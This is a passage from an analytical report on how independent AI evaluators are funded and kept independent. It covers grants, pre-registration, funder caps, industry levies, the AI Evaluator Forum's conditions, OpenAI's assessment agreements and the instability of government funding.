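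The evidence on secure funding and free choice of topic comes from US biologists. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which gives long grants and lets researchers change direction, with similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary government grants. The Howard Hughes group produced many more highly cited papers and explored more new subjects. This suggests that secure researchers take more risks with their topics, but it doesn't show that they criticise their funders more.

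Pre-registration means publishing a plan before seeing the results. *PREP-Eval v1.0* adapts the practice to AI evaluations. Researchers who follow it are expected to record and justify any changes to the plan, which makes selective reporting easier to spot. The best evidence for pre-registration comes from large US trials of treatments for heart disease. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) found that 17 of 30 trials published before 2000 reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 published afterwards, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Other practices also changed in those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

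With a registered plan, our fellow could not have decided after seeing the results whether to lead with long or short sessions. But she discovered the log problem by accident, so no plan could have included it. She could report it as an unplanned finding, then register a second test. A plan also doesn't protect her from changes the company makes. The Meta election teams registered their plans, but Facebook's emergency measures still complicated one of the results.

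A cap on any one funder's share can greatly reduce an organisation's funding. Epoch AI's listed donors other than Coefficient Giving have given about $2.3 million since 2022. If Epoch had limited each donor to half of its donations, it could have accepted only about $2.3 million from Coefficient Giving instead of about $47.8 million, and its total donations would have been more than 90% lower. A cap makes more sense as a target for an established organisation than as a rule for a new one. Refusing company money makes a cap harder to meet because it leaves fewer possible funders.

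Before accepting a commission from a lab, Epoch AI considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes. It also tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants do, so that its donors don't subsidise companies. Neither is an absolute condition, and Epoch makes exceptions for some confidential government work. Editorial freedom alone wouldn't have prevented the FrontierMath dispute, which was about ownership and access.

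The AI Now Institute, a New York policy group that often criticises large technology companies, refuses corporate money. Its researchers mostly study laws, markets and public documents, so they seldom need a lab's cooperation. METR also refuses the labs' money but still depends on them for access. Refusal therefore works best for research on how companies behave, which is also the work that labs are least likely to fund.

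Recusal is harder when there are fewer experts. Bengio could leave the room while a panel of ten discussed LawZero, but METR has too few staff to apply its own conflict policy as easily.

### Making every lab pay

An industry-wide fund could pay evaluators without letting any company choose its own. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggest that each leading company contribute 0.05% of what it invests in developing general-purpose AI, roughly $10–50 million. An independent nonprofit would choose and pay the assessors, and would regularly rotate those assigned to each company. Koivula and Tlaie want to avoid a repeat of Enron, whose auditor earned millions in consulting fees from the company and overlooked signs of fraud.

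An experiment in India strongly supports this kind of arrangement. Factories in Gujarat had to hire their own pollution auditors, who often reported false readings just below the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) had auditors randomly assigned to a random group of factories and paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

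The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the central pool and how much from the rechecks. A second inspector can also measure the same chimney, but methods for testing AI systems are still unsettled. An AI fund would need to pay for repeat evaluations as well as initial ones.

The main weakness of Koivula and Tlaie's plan is that it is voluntary. A company could stop paying after a bad report, and one that never joined would save money while its rivals paid. Koivula and Tlaie also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provide the first money, which would give it an early say in the rules. Tlaie was working at SaferAI, which assesses AI companies and might benefit from such a fund. This conflict of interest doesn't weaken the Indian evidence.

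A compulsory levy would stop companies from leaving. After Enron collapsed, the US Congress created a regulator for auditors and funded it through compulsory fees, mostly on listed companies. Those companies can't withhold the fees if they dislike an inspection. But they still choose and pay their own auditors, so lawmakers copying the scheme for AI would have to decide separately who appoints the evaluators.

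A levy would mainly protect the evaluator's future income. It wouldn't give the evaluator access to training records unless the same law required labs to hand them over. Whoever ran the fund could also become as dominant as Coefficient Giving is now, so the fund would need several panels that judge proposals differently.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

In September 2026, six days after Dario Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators employee-like access, the AI Evaluator Forum published a letter setting out conditions for doing this credibly. More than 100 people signed the letter, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton backed it, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

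The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) would bar frontier labs from owning or governing an evaluator, or doing other significant business with it. Evaluators would keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depended on their findings. Labs should use several evaluators with different expertise and let them say where they disagree. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms.

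These conditions allow a lab to pay a fixed fee. SecureBio's paid evaluation of GPT-5.5 could meet them, but Epoch might not because of its other work for OpenAI. This distinction is reasonable, since Enron's auditor had a lucrative second business to protect. But an evaluator on a fixed fee still has an incentive to please the lab so that it is hired again, and only a central fund or a refusal to take fees addresses that incentive.

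OpenAI's November agreements show how a lab could meet the letter's specific minimum on ownership and payment and still keep a lot of control. OpenAI chose four organisations with different specialities, as the letter recommends. But *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessment team and chooses which staff they may speak to. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI. NPR reported that Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. These limits conflict with the letter's broader demand for "robust protections against interference", but a company could dispute what that means. A rule that evaluators choose their own team and can speak privately to any willing employee would be harder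 to evade.

The Forum has an interest in the outcome. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) shows that its chair, Conrad Stosz, is also head of governance at Transluce, one of the organisations OpenAI chose. The Forum's members benefit if labs hire more evaluators, but they could also lose work under strict conditions, so self-interest doesn't explain the letter very well.

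Nobody can enforce the letter. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that good access may achieve little if a lab ignores what evaluators find. The Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants’ audits* suggests a practical addition. When a lab wants to withhold something for safety reasons, an independent security expert would decide whether it can, and the public report would still include the evaluator's conclusion, the reason for the redaction and any serious disagreement. The lab would have to trust one more person with confidential information, but it would no longer decide alone what to withhold from the public.

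### The limits of government money

A public fund reduces researchers' dependence on labs but makes them depend on politics. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in early 2025. The international network of such institutes has also dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. New names don't prove that the work has changed, and Britain launched the Alignment Project several months after the renaming. But the AI Security Institute's *Grants* shows that governments set research topics too. The institute's Challenge Fund supports work on four security problems, while an earlier scheme, on how AI could disrupt society and infrastructure, has closed after choosing 20 projects.

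Public money can also stop with little warning. In February 2026 the British government promised that the Alignment Project's second round would open that summer. By August, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* said, without giving a reason, that applications were closed and a similar programme was "unlikely" in 2026, though the institute expected to run other academic grants. A researcher who had spent months on a proposal would have had to seek funding elsewhere, perhaps from a lab. American researchers face larger swings in funding. In 2025 the White House asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half. Congress refused most of the cut, but a university can't plan a five-year project around such uncertainty.

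Governments also depend on labs for access. The AI Security Institute advertises "priority access to top models" to potential recruits, and it gets that access through the companies' cooperation.
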